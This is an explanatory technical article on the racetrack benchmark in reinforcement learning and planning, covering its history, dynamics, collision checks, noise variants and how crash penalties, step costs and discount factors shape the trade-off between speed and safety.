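# The racetrack benchmark in reinforcement learning: trading progress against crashes

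## What the racetrack benchmark is and what it tests

The racetrack is a small simulated driving problem that artificial intelligence researchers use to study sequences of decisions. A car on a grid has a position and a velocity, and it must reach a finish line in few moves without hitting a wall. Each move can change the velocity only slightly, so the car cannot stop at once or turn sharply at speed. The problem is used mainly in reinforcement learning, where a program improves its behaviour by trial and error from numerical rewards, and in automated planning, where a program computes what to do from a full description of the problem.

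### From squared paper to a decision problem

The benchmark began as a pencil-and-paper game for two or more players. On squared paper, the players draw two loops, one inside the other, as the edges of a track, and draw a line across it for the start and finish. On each turn, a player moves a car by repeating its previous move or by landing on any of the eight grid points around the spot where a repeat would end. If the last move went four squares right and two up, the next can go three, four or five right and one, two or three up. Nobody knows who invented the game, though people were playing it by the 1960s. Martin Gardner published the rules in his *Scientific American* column in January 1973. He got them from the computer scientist Jürg Nievergelt, who had learned the game on a trip to Switzerland.

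Players never agreed on how to penalize a crash. Under some house rules, a crashed car leaves the game. Under others, it must brake, turn round and re-enter the track behind the point where it left. A third kind of rule gives the car a damage point for every square of its last move and removes it after about five points. Researchers inherited the question of how to penalize crashes, and their different answers account for many of the differences between versions of the benchmark.

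The research version usually has a single car and no opponents. *Tracking the Race* (Gros, 2021), a master's thesis at Saarland University, models it as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for problems in which each choice affects what the decision-maker faces next.

The *state* is the car's position and velocity, each with a horizontal and a vertical component. A driver needs to know both to choose the next move, because a car just before a bend may get round it at speed 1 but not at speed 5. An *action* is an acceleration that adds −1, 0 or +1 to the horizontal velocity and, separately, to the vertical velocity, so there are nine actions. Gros assumes a wet road, so with probability 0.1 the chosen acceleration fails and the car keeps its old velocity. Researchers call this probability the noise. A *policy* is the rule that picks an acceleration for every state, and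 it can be a table or a neural network.

A *reward* is a number that the designer attaches to each move. For reinforcement learning, Gros pays 100 for reaching the finish line, subtracts 50 for a crash and gives 0 for everything else. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the run, with distant rewards counting for less. If R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on are the rewards of successive moves, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1, the return is

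G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With Gros's rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, a car that finishes on its 15th move earns 100 × 0.99¹⁴, or about 87, and one that finishes on its 20th earns about 83. The rewards include no time penalty, so only the discount factor makes a faster finish worth more.

The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the expected return if the car takes that action now and follows the policy from then on. Suppose the car must brake on this move or hit a wall, and that successful braking leaves it in a state with an expected return of 80. With noise of 0.1, the Q-value of braking is 0.9 × 0.99 × 80 − 0.1 × 50, or about 66. Any action that does not brake has a Q-value of −50. Given the Q-values of the best possible policy, the car can drive well by taking the action with the largest Q-value in each state, but finding those Q-values is hard.

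### Planning with a model and learning without one

A planner is given the locations of the walls, the rules for how the car moves and the probability that an acceleration fails, so it can compute the Q-values before the car moves. A learner starts without this information, so it has to drive the car and adjust its Q-value estimates based on what happens.

The racetrack's history in AI goes back at least to "Learning to act using real-time dynamic programming", a paper by Andrew Barto, Steven Bradtke and Satinder Singh. In *A. G. Barto's Publications*, Barto dates the paper to 1995 and an earlier version, a technical report, to January 1993. Real-time dynamic programming (RTDP) is a planning method that behaves much like a learner. The older method, value iteration, repeatedly goes through every state on the track and recalculates how good each one is from the values of the states that can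 follow it. RTDP makes the same calculation only for states that the car reaches on simulated runs. At each move it uses the known rules to compare the nine accelerations, updates the value of the current state and takes the acceleration that looks best.

RTDP saves work because good driving never visits most of the track's states. On one small track with a single right turn, a car can reach 9,115 states, but optimal driving visits only about 599 of them. Value iteration needed 252,784 updates on average before its values settled, and RTDP needed 127,600. Both produced policies that took between 14 and 15 moves to finish. The twofold difference overstates RTDP's advantage a little, since value iteration had already found a nearly optimal policy after 136,725 updates and spent the rest refining values that no longer affected the driving. Stopping it at that point would have required knowing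 that the policy was good enough, and checking this takes extra computation.

After a crash in that experiment, the car went back to the starting line and the run continued. Every move carried a penalty of 1. Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning uses the same rules in a programming exercise that has introduced many students to the problem. The exercise calls for a Monte Carlo method, which simulates complete runs and averages the returns that followed each choice.

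The restart rule also affects whether the proof that RTDP finds an optimal policy applies, because the proof assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty. A policy can meet this condition if the car can always start again. If a crash ends the run and the road is slippery, no policy can meet it on a track with a bend, because enough failed accelerations in a row will carry any moving car into a wall. The designer then has to decide how much risk of crashing is acceptable.

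Gros credits Blai Bonet and Hector Geffner with the first use of the racetrack in planning research. They also tried to make RTDP converge faster in *Labeled RTDP* (2003).

### Why the car has to look ahead

The benchmark has two objectives, making progress and avoiding crashes, and momentum brings them into conflict. Suppose a car is heading at speed 5 for a wall too wide to steer around, and it can lose one unit of speed per move. Under full braking it covers 4, 3, 2 and then 1 more cells before stopping, ten in all. In general, a car at speed *v* needs *v*(*v* − 1)/2 free cells to stop. With only nine free cells, the car at speed 5 will hit the wall on its fourth move whatever the driver does. The mistake was going that fast at that point, and a policy that looked only one or two moves ahead would not have detected it.

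Noise makes the margin matter even when a stop is possible. Suppose a car at speed 5 has exactly ten free cells and each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.1. All five attempts must succeed, including the last one, which takes the speed from 1 to 0. This happens with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the car crashes in about 41% of cases. A car that reaches the same spot at speed 4 needs only six cells to stop. The four spare cells are enough to prevent a crash after any single failure, and the chance of crashing is about 5%.

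At these speeds, the slower car loses little time, taking five moves instead of four on a straight of twenty cells. Whether saving a move is worth the extra risk depends on how heavily the designer penalizes time and crashes. With the same dynamics, a cautious policy can be optimal under one set of penalties and an aggressive policy under another.

Gros also points out that the decisions that minimise time to the goal take the car very close to dangerous states. This is safe if every later decision is perfect, but a learned policy will make small errors, and a small error near a wall at high speed can cause a crash. A policy that copies the fastest driving almost perfectly may therefore be much less safe than its accuracy suggests.

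### One name, many versions

The racetrack benchmark has no official version. Its versions share a car with momentum, small accelerations, walls and a finish line, but most other details vary. The Saarland project page *Racetrack Variants* describes scripts that change the noise, the starting position and velocity, how the program detects collisions, and whether the car must park on the goal line or can drive through it. A later version adds fuel tanks of different sizes, engines with different limits on speed and acceleration, and surfaces of ice, tarmac and sand, each with its own noise.

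The objective also varies. In the textbook exercise, the car should finish as quickly as possible, and a crash is bad only because it wastes time. In *Racetrack Variants*, the aim is to reach the goal with the highest possible probability and crash as rarely as possible, regardless of speed. Gros uses two objectives in one thesis. For planning, every move carries the same penalty, which favours the shortest route, while reinforcement learning uses the rewards of 100 and −50. A policy that is excellent by one of these standards can be mediocre by another, so a claim that a method "solves the racetrack" means little unless the reader knows which version it refers to.

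Many versions combine progress and crashes into one reward, as the textbook exercise does by measuring both in lost moves. This suits most algorithms, which expect a single reward, but it sets the trade-off between time and crashes before any driving starts. Other researchers keep different rewards separate for longer. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes a general design in which a separate learner estimates Q-values for each reward, and a central arbitrator picks the action whose Q-values have the largest sum.

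Some continuous driving simulators are also called "racetrack", and results from the grid do not automatically transfer to them. In realistic racing, position and speed vary smoothly and the car responds non-linearly to its controls. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues, 2025) addresses that kind of problem, where a change of tyres can alter how the car handles. The grid version does not model tyres, and on a small track a computer can list every state the car could reach.

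### Scoring a policy

Researchers test a policy by letting it drive many runs and recording how each one ends. A run can reach the goal, end in a wall or time out, which happens when the car uses up a maximum number of moves without doing either. The share of runs that end in a wall is the *crash rate*. Gros's evaluation tool reports the share of each outcome, along with the average reward and the average number of steps taken to reach the goal. It tests every policy on the same random simulations so that none looks better merely because it drew easier starts.

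The timeout share is needed because a policy can avoid crashes without making progress. Where the rules allow a car to stand still, a policy that never leaves the starting line has a crash rate of zero and a timeout rate of 100%. A tight limit on moves counts against cautious policies because it turns some slow but successful runs into timeouts. In the restart version, no run ends in a crash, so a crash rate requires counting the crashes during each run. The number of moves alone doesn't separate slow driving from repeated attempts.

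The average number of steps needs the most careful interpretation because it covers only successful runs. Suppose half the runs start close to the finish and take 8 steps, while the other half start farther away and take 20. A policy that completes every run averages 14 steps. A policy that drives the short runs equally well but crashes on every long one averages 8, so it looks much faster on this metric alone.

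## Building the track and the car

A track is a grid in which each cell is open road, wall, start line or finish line, and everything outside the grid counts as wall. A run normally begins with the car at rest on a random cell of the start line. The program needs a rule that turns an acceleration into a new position, and a test for whether the car hit anything along the way.

### One move with numbers

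Let the car be at (x, y) with velocity (vx, vy), and let the chosen acceleration be (ax, ay), where each part is −1, 0 or +1. If the acceleration works, the new velocity and position are

vx′ = vx + ax, vy′ = vy + ay

x′ = x + vx′, y′ = y + vy′

The program updates the velocity before it moves the car, so braking shortens the move in the same step. With noise of 0.1, the program replaces one acceleration in ten, on average, with (0, 0), which has no effect if the policy had already chosen (0, 0).

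Suppose the car is at (4, 7) with velocity (3, 1), and the policy picks (+1, −1) to straighten out and speed up. With probability 0.9, the velocity becomes (4, 0) and the car lands on (8, 7). With probability 0.1, the velocity stays at (3, 1) and the car lands on (7, 8). These two cells touch at a corner, but the gap grows with each move until a later acceleration corrects the velocity. If the car coasted for three more moves, it would be at (20, 7) in the first case and (16, 11) in the second.

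These equations put no limit on speed, but the length of the track usually does. A car that accelerates from rest on every move covers 1 cell, then 2, then 3. With 34 open cells ahead, it reaches speed 7 after 28 cells, and accelerating again would take it into the wall. Some versions cap the speed at a lower value. In the textbook exercise, each part of the velocity must lie between 0 and 4, and the car may not stop once it has left the start line. This works for the exercise's right turns because the car only needs to go up and to the right. It would not work on a ring, where the car would also need negative velocities. A programmer who adds a cap also has to decide how to handle an acceleration that would break it. One simple option is to leave that part of the velocity unchanged.

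### Checking the path for walls

A fast car jumps several cells in one move, so checking only the landing cell would let it leap over walls. Gros counts a crash if any cell on the straight line between the old and new positions is a wall. To find those cells, the program marks *n* equally spaced points along the line, the last of them at the landing position, and rounds each to the nearest cell. Point number *k* is

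(x + k·vx′/n, y + k·vy′/n), for k = 1, 2, …, n

An earlier version by Bonet and Geffner set *n* to the horizontal speed, |vx′|. Gros sets it to the larger of |vx′| and |vy′|, because the earlier rule gives very few points to check when the car moves mostly up or down.

Suppose a car at (3, 2) has a new velocity of (1, 5), and a solid wall fills row 4. Because the horizontal speed is 1, the earlier rule checks only the landing cell, (4, 7), which is open road, so the car passes through the wall. With *n* = 5, the points are (3.2, 3), (3.4, 4), (3.6, 5), (3.8, 6) and (4, 7), which round to the cells (3, 3), (3, 4), (4, 5), (4, 6) and (4, 7). The cell (3, 4) is in the wall, so the program records a crash. The earlier rule would also have caught the crash if the wall were vertical and the velocity were (5, 1), because it would have checked five points. That rule can therefore miss horizontal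 walls but not vertical ones, and a learner that gets higher returns for faster finishes can learn to drive through the walls it misses.

When *n* is the larger of the two speeds, each checked cell touches the one before it, so the car cannot jump a wall whose cells join along their edges. The check is still approximate. On a move of (1, 1), the program checks only the landing cell, so a car can slip diagonally between two wall cells that meet at a corner. Rounding can also cause errors. A move of (2, 1) passes halfway between two rows, and Python rounds 2.5 to 2 but 3.5 to 4. Unless the programmer fixes a rule for ties, the same move could hit a wall in one part of the map and miss an identical wall one row higher.

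The finish line needs the same test, because a car can cross it in the middle of a move. Gros checks the cells along the move in order, and the car finishes if it reaches the line before any wall and crashes otherwise. A car can therefore cross the line at full speed without risk from walls beyond it.

Some of the models on the *Racetrack Variants* page require the car to park on the finish line instead, which changes how it should drive the last stretch. If the car starts from rest on a straight with the line 20 cells ahead, driving through takes six moves, at speeds 1 to 6. If parking means coming to rest exactly on the line, it takes at least nine moves without noise, at speeds 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

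Path checking takes time, but its result for a given position and new velocity never changes because the walls don't move. In *Focused Real-Time Dynamic Programming for MDPs*, Smith and Simmons (2006) ran the check only when their planner first examined a state, then stored the result.

The dynamics also include what happens to the car after a crash, whatever the penalty for crashing. Gros ends the run. Smith and Simmons put the car back on a start cell at zero velocity. Bonet and Geffner's *Solving Stochastic Shortest-Path Problems with RTDP* leaves the car on the cell it occupied before the move and sets its velocity to zero. That last rule lets the car use a wall as a brake. A car at speed 5 needs five successful accelerations to stop on open road, but it can stop in one move by driving into a wall. If crashing carries no greater penalty than any other move, the fastest route may include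 a deliberate crash.

### Other kinds of noise

Most versions use 0.1 as the chance of failure, but they don't all define failure the same way. In Bonet and Geffner's transition formula, a failed control leaves the entire state unchanged, including the car's position. Taken literally, this means the car waits for a turn and then continues at its old velocity, so a failure delays the car but can never push it into a wall. In the usual version, the car keeps moving when a control fails, so noise can cause crashes. If Bonet and Geffner's experiments followed the formula as written, their noise of 0.1 was much less dangerous than the same level in Gros's thesis.

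Smith and Simmons kept the rolling car and made the noise worse in two ways. One version raises the chance of a skid from 0.1 to 0.3. The other replaces skids with wind, which has a 0.1 chance on each move of adding a further acceleration, drawn at random from the eight that are not (0, 0). A skid can only cancel the chosen acceleration, so each action has at most two outcomes. With wind, each action has nine, and the car's velocity can change by 2 in one direction on a single move. Wind is especially dangerous in tight places because six of the eight gusts push the car sideways. In a straight corridor one cell wide, even a car steered straight has a 7.5% chance of crashing on every move.

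The extra outcomes also made planning harder. On a large track from the original RTDP experiments, the algorithm needed 5.3 million value updates to get within 0.001 of the right answer with ordinary noise, 10.3 million with the higher chance of skidding and 149 million with wind. On a large ring-shaped track, it needed 3.4, 8.0 and 16.4 million. Wind multiplied the number of updates by about 28 on the first track and about 5 on the second, so a reader cannot judge a version's difficulty from its noise level alone.

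In *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Gros, Höller and colleagues (2020) make the road slippery by default but offer a deterministic option in which every acceleration works. They also let the car start anywhere on the map or with a random velocity.

### The standard maps

Three maps recur in the Saarland work: Barto-small, Barto-big and the ring. On Barto-small, the car starts at the left edge, drives right and then makes a left turn up to the finish line in the upper right corner. The grid measures 12 by 35 cells, or 14 by 37 with its surrounding wall, and the finish line is three cells long. Gros describes the map as spacious, with only a few places where the car has to pass close to a wall. The ring is narrow, so the car is near a wall all the way round. A failed acceleration is therefore much more likely to cause a crash on the ring than on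 a wide track, where a car that fails to turn at the right moment often just takes the bend a little wider.

The number of states a car can reach measures a track's size better than the number of cells does, because the car can enter each cell at many velocities. Bonet and Geffner counted these states for the two tracks from the original RTDP paper and for a third track they designed.

| Track in Bonet and Geffner | Reachable states | Value iteration updates | Time in seconds |
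|---|---|---|---|
| First original track | 9,312 | 186,240 | 8.4 |
| Second original track | 23,881 | 620,906 | 25.5 |
| Their own track | 172,216 | 3,788,752 | 207.0 |

The updates and times are for the strictest precision setting, on a workstation from around 2000. Dividing the updates by the number of states gives 20, 26 and 22 passes over the states. Value iteration needed about the same number of passes on a track 18 times larger, so nearly all the extra work came from the larger number of states in each pass.

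These counts exclude states the car can never reach. When Bonet and Geffner first ran value iteration, they allowed every horizontal velocity up to half the number of columns and every vertical velocity up to half the number of rows, in both directions. On a 12 by 35 grid, that gives 35 horizontal and 13 vertical velocities, or 455 combinations for each of the 420 cells. The table could have up to 191,100 entries, most of them for speeds no car could reach on such a short track. With unreachable states included, their own track was too big for the machine. Once they had listed the reachable states, value iteration solved it in under four minutes.

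State counts can differ between papers, even for a map with the same name. The original RTDP work reported 9,115 reachable states on its small track, while Bonet and Geffner found 9,312. The noise cannot explain the gap, because a failed acceleration has the same effect as choosing (0, 0) or waiting, so it adds no reachable states. The crash rule might explain it, because a car that stops beside a wall after a crash can occupy states that a car sent back to the start never visits. Small differences in the path check could also explain it.

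### Fuel, engines and road surfaces

Gros, Höller and colleagues name traffic, changing weather and fuel consumption among the things the racetrack leaves out. The later models on the *Racetrack Variants* page add fuel, along with different engines and road surfaces. All the models on the page are written in JANI, a language for describing systems that involve chance and choice. Most leading *model checkers*, programs that compute the probability of an event from a full description of a system, can read JANI. Researchers can therefore use the racetrack to verify a policy as well as to train one.

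The scripts for the simple version can write a separate model file for each starting point in a list. The version with added features uses Momba, a Python tool for building and analysing JANI models, to generate a family of models that each combine a car with a type of ground.

The tank limits how much fuel the car can use on a run. The state has to include the remaining fuel, because two cars with the same position and velocity may need different accelerations if one has a full tank and the other is nearly empty. A tank with 20 possible levels could multiply the number of states by up to 20.

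Stronger acceleration changes the problem more than a higher top speed does, if it also applies to braking. A car that could change its speed by 2 on each move would need 2 cells to stop from speed 4, while the ordinary car needs 6. From speed 8 it would need 12 cells instead of 28. It could therefore brake much later, so more of the track would be safe at high speed.

Because ice, sand and tarmac differ in noise, a policy that is safe on tarmac can be reckless on ice.

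### Braking in a dead end

Suppose a car is heading towards a wall at the end of a straight corridor that is too narrow to turn in. If the car brakes on every move, it needs *v*(*v* − 1)/2 free cells to stop from speed *v*, or 6 cells from speed 4. This assumes that the program updates the velocity before the position. Updating the position first would move the car 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cells.

A car that starts with a random velocity can easily be moving too fast to stop before it hits a wall. Gros left out tests in which the car began on the start line with a random velocity, because most of these starts were unsolvable.

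With noise of 0.1 and exactly six free cells, the car stops in time only if all four braking actions work the first time. The chance of this is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, so the car crashes in 34.4% of cases.

With ten free cells there are four to spare. A brake that fails at speed 4 carries the car 4 cells and leaves it at speed 4, so it uses up all the spare room. A failure at speed 3 uses three spare cells, one at speed 2 uses two, and one at speed 1 uses one. The car stops in time if the speeds at which its brakes fail add up to 4 or less, which can happen in the following ways:

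- No failures: one way.
- One failure: four ways, at speed 1, 2, 3 or 4.
- Two failures: four ways, at speeds 1 and 1, 2 and 1, 2 and 2, or 3 and 1.
- Three failures: two ways, all at speed 1, or one at speed 2 and two at speed 1.
- Four failures: one way, all at speed 1.

Every car that stops has made exactly four successful brakes, which contribute a factor of 0.9⁴, and each failure contributes a further factor of 0.1. The chance of stopping is therefore

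0.9⁴ × (1 + 4 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.001 + 0.0001) = 0.6561 × 1.4421 ≈ 0.946

and the chance of crashing is 5.4%. The same count works for other distances and for the higher noise level that Smith and Simmons used.

| Free cells at speed 4 | Crash chance, noise 0.1 | Crash chance, noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34.4% | 76.0% |
| 7 | 27.8% | 68.8% |
| 8 | 20.6% | 59.4% |
| 9 | 13.3% | 49.4% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 37.0% |
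| 11 | 3.9% | 31.2% |

With noise of 0.1, each cell from the seventh to the tenth cuts the crash chance by seven or eight percentage points, because each one lets the car survive a single brake failure at a higher speed. The eleventh cell cuts it by only 1.5 points, since it helps only when at least two brakes fail. With noise of 0.3, double failures are common, and the car crashes more than a third of the time even with four spare cells.

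The corridor's length is usually fixed, but a policy can reduce its crash risk by entering more slowly. A car that enters the six-cell corridor at speed 3 needs only three cells to stop, and with noise of 0.1 its chance of crashing is 3.7%, compared with 34.4% at speed 4.

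## Turning progress and crashes into one reward

A designer who combines progress and crashes into one reward has to decide how much time it is worth losing to avoid a crash. The designer can encourage progress by penalising every move, by rewarding the finish and discounting late arrivals, or by rewarding distance gained. A crash can send the car back to the start, end the run, or end the run and carry a penalty. Some combinations of these choices give a higher reward to a car that crashes in more than a third of its attempts than to one that never crashes.

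To compare the rewards, suppose an aggressive policy either finishes or crashes on its 12th move, and a cautious policy always finishes on its 20th. For most rewards, there is a crash rate at which the two policies have the same expected return. The aggressive policy is better under that reward only if it crashes less often than this, so this rate is the highest crash risk worth taking to save eight moves.

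### A crash that only wastes time

Under the textbook exercise's restart rule, a crash costs only the moves it wastes, at 1 per move.

If the aggressive policy crashes with probability *p*, it needs 1/(1 − *p*) attempts on average, at 12 moves each. It ties with the cautious policy when

12 / (1 − p) = 20

which gives *p* = 0.4, or 40%. At that rate the car crashes twice for every three times it finishes. This is a sensible reward for a game in which crashing is a nuisance, and a poor one for studying safe driving.

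The restart rule penalizes crashes least near the start line, where the car has the fewest moves to lose. If the aggressive policy's crashes all happened on the 4th move, each would waste four moves instead of 12, and the crash rate at which the two policies tie would rise to 67%.

### A crash that ends the run

In the version that Gros uses for learning, a crash ends the run and the finish is worth 100. With a crash penalty of *C* and a discount factor of γ, the two policies tie when

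γ¹¹ × [100(1 − p) − Cp] = 100γ¹⁹

and therefore when

p = (1 − γ⁸) / (1 + C/100)

The numerator is the share of the goal reward that the cautious policy loses by arriving eight moves later. The denominator is the loss from a crash, which combines the forfeited goal reward and the penalty, measured in goal rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 50, the two policies tie at 0.0773/1.5, or 5.2%.

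| Crash penalty | Discount factor | Crash rate at the tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 7.7% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 6.4% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5.2% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 3.9% |
| 50 | 0.95 | 22.4% |
| 50 | 0.9 | 38.0% |

Raising the crash penalty from 0 to 100 only halves the crash probability at which the two policies tie, because a car that crashes already loses the goal reward. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 multiplies that probability by seven. At 0.9, the cautious policy loses 57% of the goal reward by arriving eight moves late, so a lot of risk becomes worth taking. The designer would have to raise the penalty from 50 to about 1,000 to bring the probability back down to 5.2%.

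In this version of the racetrack, the discount factor is the only reason to hurry, which makes it the main control on risk. Programmers often treat it as a technical setting and adjust it until training is stable, but changing it also changes the trade-off between speed and safety, even when the rewards stay at 100 and −50. Two studies with the same rewards but different discount factors are therefore training for different driving.

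A step cost can also make faster policies score higher. Suppose each move has a reward of −1, nothing is discounted, the goal reward stays at 100 and the crash penalty stays at 50. Saving eight moves is then worth 8, and crashing instead of finishing loses 150, so the two policies tie at a crash risk of 8/150, or 5.3%. This is almost the same as the tie with a discount factor of 0.99. But when Gros used a step cost alongside a goal reward and a crash penalty, training converged less well. Two rewards can rank finished policies in nearly the same way but differ in how easily a network learns from them.

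Step costs favor crashing when a crash ends the run and nothing else discourages it. With a reward of -1 per move and no goal reward or crash penalty, the aggressive policy gets a return of -12 and the cautious one -20, even if the aggressive policy crashes every time. Driving straight into the nearest wall scores higher still. To prevent this, the crash penalty must exceed the total step cost that a crash avoids. If a car can crash on its first move, the penalty must be more than 19 when the finish is 20 moves away, and more than 59 when it is 60 moves away.

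A reward that is negative on most steps gives a learner a reason to end the run early, even by crashing. This may have happened in a robotics experiment in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026). An arm had to reach a target among pillars, with a fixed penalty for each step and a further penalty that grew with its distance from the target. In preliminary training, where collisions ended the run, a policy without the paper's added safety term came to collide 100% of the time, though training can also collapse for other reasons. The experimenters then let the arm pass through the pillars and penalized it for each step spent inside one.

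### Paying for distance

A reward for reaching the goal arrives only at the end, and a car that drives at random may crash thousands of times before it gets there. Rewarding distance, which is common in racing, gives the learner feedback on every move. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues, 2025) used the distance gained along the centre line since the last step, with −1 for leaving the track and a discount factor of 0.99. Its policy, trained only in simulation, drove a small-scale car round a real 17-metre track faster than an expert human driver.

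A crash forfeits less under a distance reward, because the car keeps the reward it collected before hitting the wall. Suppose the reward of 100 is spread evenly along the track and both policies drive at a steady pace. An aggressive car that crashes on its 12th move has already collected its reward for eleven twelfths of the distance. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no crash penalty, the two policies tie at a crash probability of 49%, compared with 7.7% when the whole reward is given at the finish line. A penalty of 50 lowers the tie to 7.0%, and a penalty of 100 lowers it to 3.7%. A designer who switches from a goal reward to a distance reward therefore needs the penalty much more.

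This changes again if there is no finish line and the car can keep earning reward lap after lap. In the simulation that Czechmanowski and colleagues used, a step lasts 0.05 seconds, so a car moving at 4 metres per second gains 0.2 metres per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted sum of these gains over an endless run is 0.2/0.01, or 20 metres. A crash that ended the run for good would lose all of that, so an explicit penalty of 1 would add little.

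In drone racing, *SkyDreamer* (2025) dropped the penalty for hitting a gate because it hindered learning. The penalty also had no added benefit, since a collision already ended the run and the drone lost its future reward.

There is also a way to guide the car with distance while leaving the ranking of policies alone. The designer keeps the goal reward and the crash penalty and gives each state a *potential* Φ, such as the share of the track already covered. Each move from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns an extra

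γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When we add up these discounted extras over a run, all the terms cancel except the potential at the start and at the end. If the potential is zero after either a finish or a crash, the sum is −Φ(start) for every policy, so the tie stays at 5.2%. The extra on the final move cancels the extras the car received for progress, so it gains nothing by getting most of the way round and then crashing.

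Researchers at first overlooked the condition on the end of the run. Gros notes that they thought the method preserved the best policy, but that this turned out to be wrong in general and Marek Grzes later fixed it.

### What happened when the penalty changed

The tie calculation compares existing policies, so it cannot show whether a network will learn them. Gros tested whether networks would learn them by training with different penalties. He kept the goal reward at 100 and the discount factor at 0.99, and varied the penalty from 0 to 100 on two maps, the spacious Barto-small and the narrow ring. For each setting, he trained six networks from different random seeds and averaged the results, because the seed alone could change how training went. Some networks always started from the start line and others from anywhere on the track, with and without noise.

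He writes penalties as negative numbers and usually calls one "higher" when it is nearer zero, so when he concludes that higher penalties make policies riskier, he means milder penalties. In a few places, though, he uses "too high" to mean too severe.

On Barto-small, the penalty made little difference to cars that started anywhere on the track, although they won slightly less often when it was 20 or less. It mattered a great deal for cars that started from the start line, where severe penalties made the networks worse at reaching the goal and kept some from ever learning to reach it. The penalty had to be no more than about 60 without noise and about 30 with noise. The best range across all settings was 20 to 30, and Gros preferred a value near 20 because smaller penalties also produced faster driving. Performance also dipped at a penalty of exactly 70, for reasons that remained unexplained.

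On the ring, by contrast, a penalty of 70 was best for cars that started anywhere. Penalties of 20 to 50 did almost as well without noise, as did penalties of 40 to 50 with noise. But training with a penalty of 70 failed when cars began at the start line. Many networks trained from there never learned the task, whatever the penalty, though more tended to succeed as the penalty shrank. Having no penalty worked badly on both maps because the networks then had trouble learning to avoid walls.

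The tie formula does not explain such large effects. Moving the penalty from 20 to 70 lowers the tie only from 6.4% to 4.5%, which should barely change the best policy. The more likely cause is early training, when the car drives at random and nearly every run ends in a wall. A severe penalty then gives most accelerations very low estimated values before the car has finished once. With no penalty, a crash forfeits no future reward until the car has first reached the goal. This may also explain why *SkyDreamer* could do without a penalty when the racetrack could not, since the drone earned progress rewards from its first moves.

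Gros concludes that there can be no general rule for the ratio of penalty to goal reward, since the ratio does not carry over even between two maps of the same game. Six seeds per setting are too few to measure small differences reliably, but this difference is large, because the same penalty is best for one kind of start and prevents learning from another.

### What happened when the discount factor changed

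The second set of experiments used discount factors of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99, 0.999 and 1, again with six seeds and both maps. Training failed at both ends of the range. To show why, the table gives the discounted value of the goal for a car that can finish in 20 moves, and the amount the car loses by wasting one move.

| Discount factor | Value of a finish 20 moves away | Loss from one wasted move |
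|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 37.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 82.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.999 | 98.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.5, the goal is worth almost nothing from the start line, so moving toward it barely raises the expected return. At 0.999, the goal is worth a lot, but a good move is worth only 0.1 more than a wasted one, and a small error in the network's estimates can hide the difference. A wasted move loses the most value at 0.95, which is also where Gros recorded the most wins on Barto-small. The match may be partly luck, but it fits the idea that learning works best when good and bad moves have clearly different values.

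On Barto-small, policies trained with a discount factor of 0.8 took the fewest steps. Those trained with 0.5 took longer, even though a lower discount factor should favor speed more strongly. Gros recommends values from 0.8 to 0.95 for this map, higher for safety and lower for speed.

The ring was harder. When networks trained from the start line without noise, some learned with discount factors from 0.5 to 0.95. With noise, only 0.5 and 0.8 worked. No value worked for all six seeds, with or without noise. Networks that trained from random starts did well at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, while 0.8 led to more timeouts. Overall, 0.95 and 0.99 were best for reaching the goal, and 0.9 was best for speed.

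The networks with a discount factor of 0.95 were among the most reliable, even though the tie calculation says a 22% crash rate is worth accepting at that setting to save eight moves. A high tolerance for risk changes the driving only if risky routes save many moves, and on a spacious map a careful route may be only a move or two longer.

With discount factors of 0.999 and 1, the car learned to reach the goal in some training runs, but then its returns collapsed. When Gros mapped the network's Q-values after such a collapse, he found that they fell as the car got closer to the finish, when they should have risen. He explains that the network estimates a state's value from the best value among the states that can follow it, and a discount factor of 1 does not reduce that value as it is passed back along the track. Every state from which the car can finish safely therefore ends up with the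 same value, however far away the finish is. By then the program has almost stopped trying random moves, so the car rarely reaches the goal by chance and the network cannot recover.

Equal values explain why a car wanders, but not why the values fall towards the goal. Errors in the network's estimates probably caused that fall. With a lower discount factor, errors of the same size would have mattered less.

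### The car that will not move

A car that never moves never hits a wall. If there is no step cost, standing still earns zero, and a learner will prefer that to driving whenever driving has a negative expected return. Leaving discounting aside, with a goal reward *G* and a crash penalty *C*, driving is worth more than standing still only if

p < G / (G + C)

With a goal reward of 100, the limit is a crash rate of 67% if the crash penalty is 50, and 50% if the penalty is 100. Any competent policy crashes far less often than this, but a policy early in training usually crashes more often.

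Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, ran into this problem with a simulated car that had to turn left across a junction without traffic lights while avoiding another car and a pedestrian. They set the reward for reaching the goal at 1 and varied the collision penalty from 1 to 5 and the penalty for each action from 0 to 0.05. With a collision penalty of 5, the car stayed at its initial position. Among the policies that took no longer on average than choosing randomly among safe actions (about 87 time steps), the safest came from a collision penalty of 1.5.

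By the formula, the limit for a penalty of 5 is one collision in six. In the same scenario, the ordinary reinforcement learning policy that Bouton and colleagues report collided in 0.96% of 10,000 runs and took 22 time steps on average. A car that drove that well would earn far more reward than a parked one, even with the penalty at 5, so refusing to move was not the best policy under that reward. More likely, the car settled on staying parked while it still drove badly, and then got no practice at driving. Bouton and colleagues then handled safety outside the reward, by restricting the car to actions with a low enough collision risk.

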